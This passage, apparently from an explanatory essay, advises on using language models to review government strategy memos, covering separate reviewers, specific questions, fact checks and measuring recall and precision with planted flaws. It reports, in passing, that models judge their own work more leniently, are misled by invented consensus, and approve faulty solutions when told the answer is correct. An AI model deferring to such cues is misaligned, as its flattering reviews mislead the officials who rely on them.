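The evidence supports some precautions, although none of these four studies tested them on strategy memos. The simplest is to keep the reviewer separate from the author. If a model wrote the memo, it is better to have it reviewed in a new conversation, where models are less lenient. Using a different model is probably better still, because *Illusions of reflection* found that a model often repeats the same kind of mistake when it tries again.

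Asking a model for objections is also more useful than asking for a grade, because a person can check the objections. When Yu and colleagues had four models score the same safety arguments, the models' individual scores agreed about as much as they would by chance.

It makes sense to get the review before anyone important has endorsed the conclusion. An invented consensus misled most of the models in the policy study, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found that models often approve a faulty solution when they are told its answer is correct. The user can remove signatures and approvals from the memo and avoid mentioning that the minister likes it. They could also ask about steps 1 to 4 before showing the model the recommendation. But the model needs to see the recommendation eventually, because it can't suggest a cheaper option without knowing what the official wants to do.

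Telling the model to be an expert is no substitute for asking it specific questions. In the policy study, the econometrician prompt did worse than a plain question, while asking for specific causes helped a lot. For the export memo, useful questions would be how each country might respond, who else sells such chips, and what the government could do for less money. The security study suggests that a list of such questions helps most with finding omissions.

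Factual premises need checks outside the memo. The reviewer can list the claims it can't confirm from the text, and a person or a search tool can then compare each with its source. This would catch the institute's missing condition and remove objections to citations that turn out to be accurate.

An organisation can estimate how well a model finds flaws in its own texts by planting flaws in them. If a colleague puts one flaw into each of 20 old memos and the model finds 13, its estimated recall is 65%, but with so few memos the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The colleague should also count each kind of flaw separately. A model that found nine of ten wrong figures and four of ten missing options would also have 65% recall, but it would be far more useful for checking numbers than for finding alternatives.

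False alarms should be counted separately. The reviewer should also read the unaltered memos, and people who know the subject should judge each of its objections, since even the originals may contain real flaws. If they consider 32 of its 80 objections worth acting on, its precision on those memos is 40%.

The colleague can plant only the flaws they can think of, so a test with planted flaws may overestimate how well the model finds the flaws that matter most. Old memos can help with this too, because the organisation may now know which of their assumptions failed. The reviewer should see only what the author could have known when writing, and the memo should concern events after the model's training data ends. Otherwise the model may find the failed assumption because it already knows what happened.
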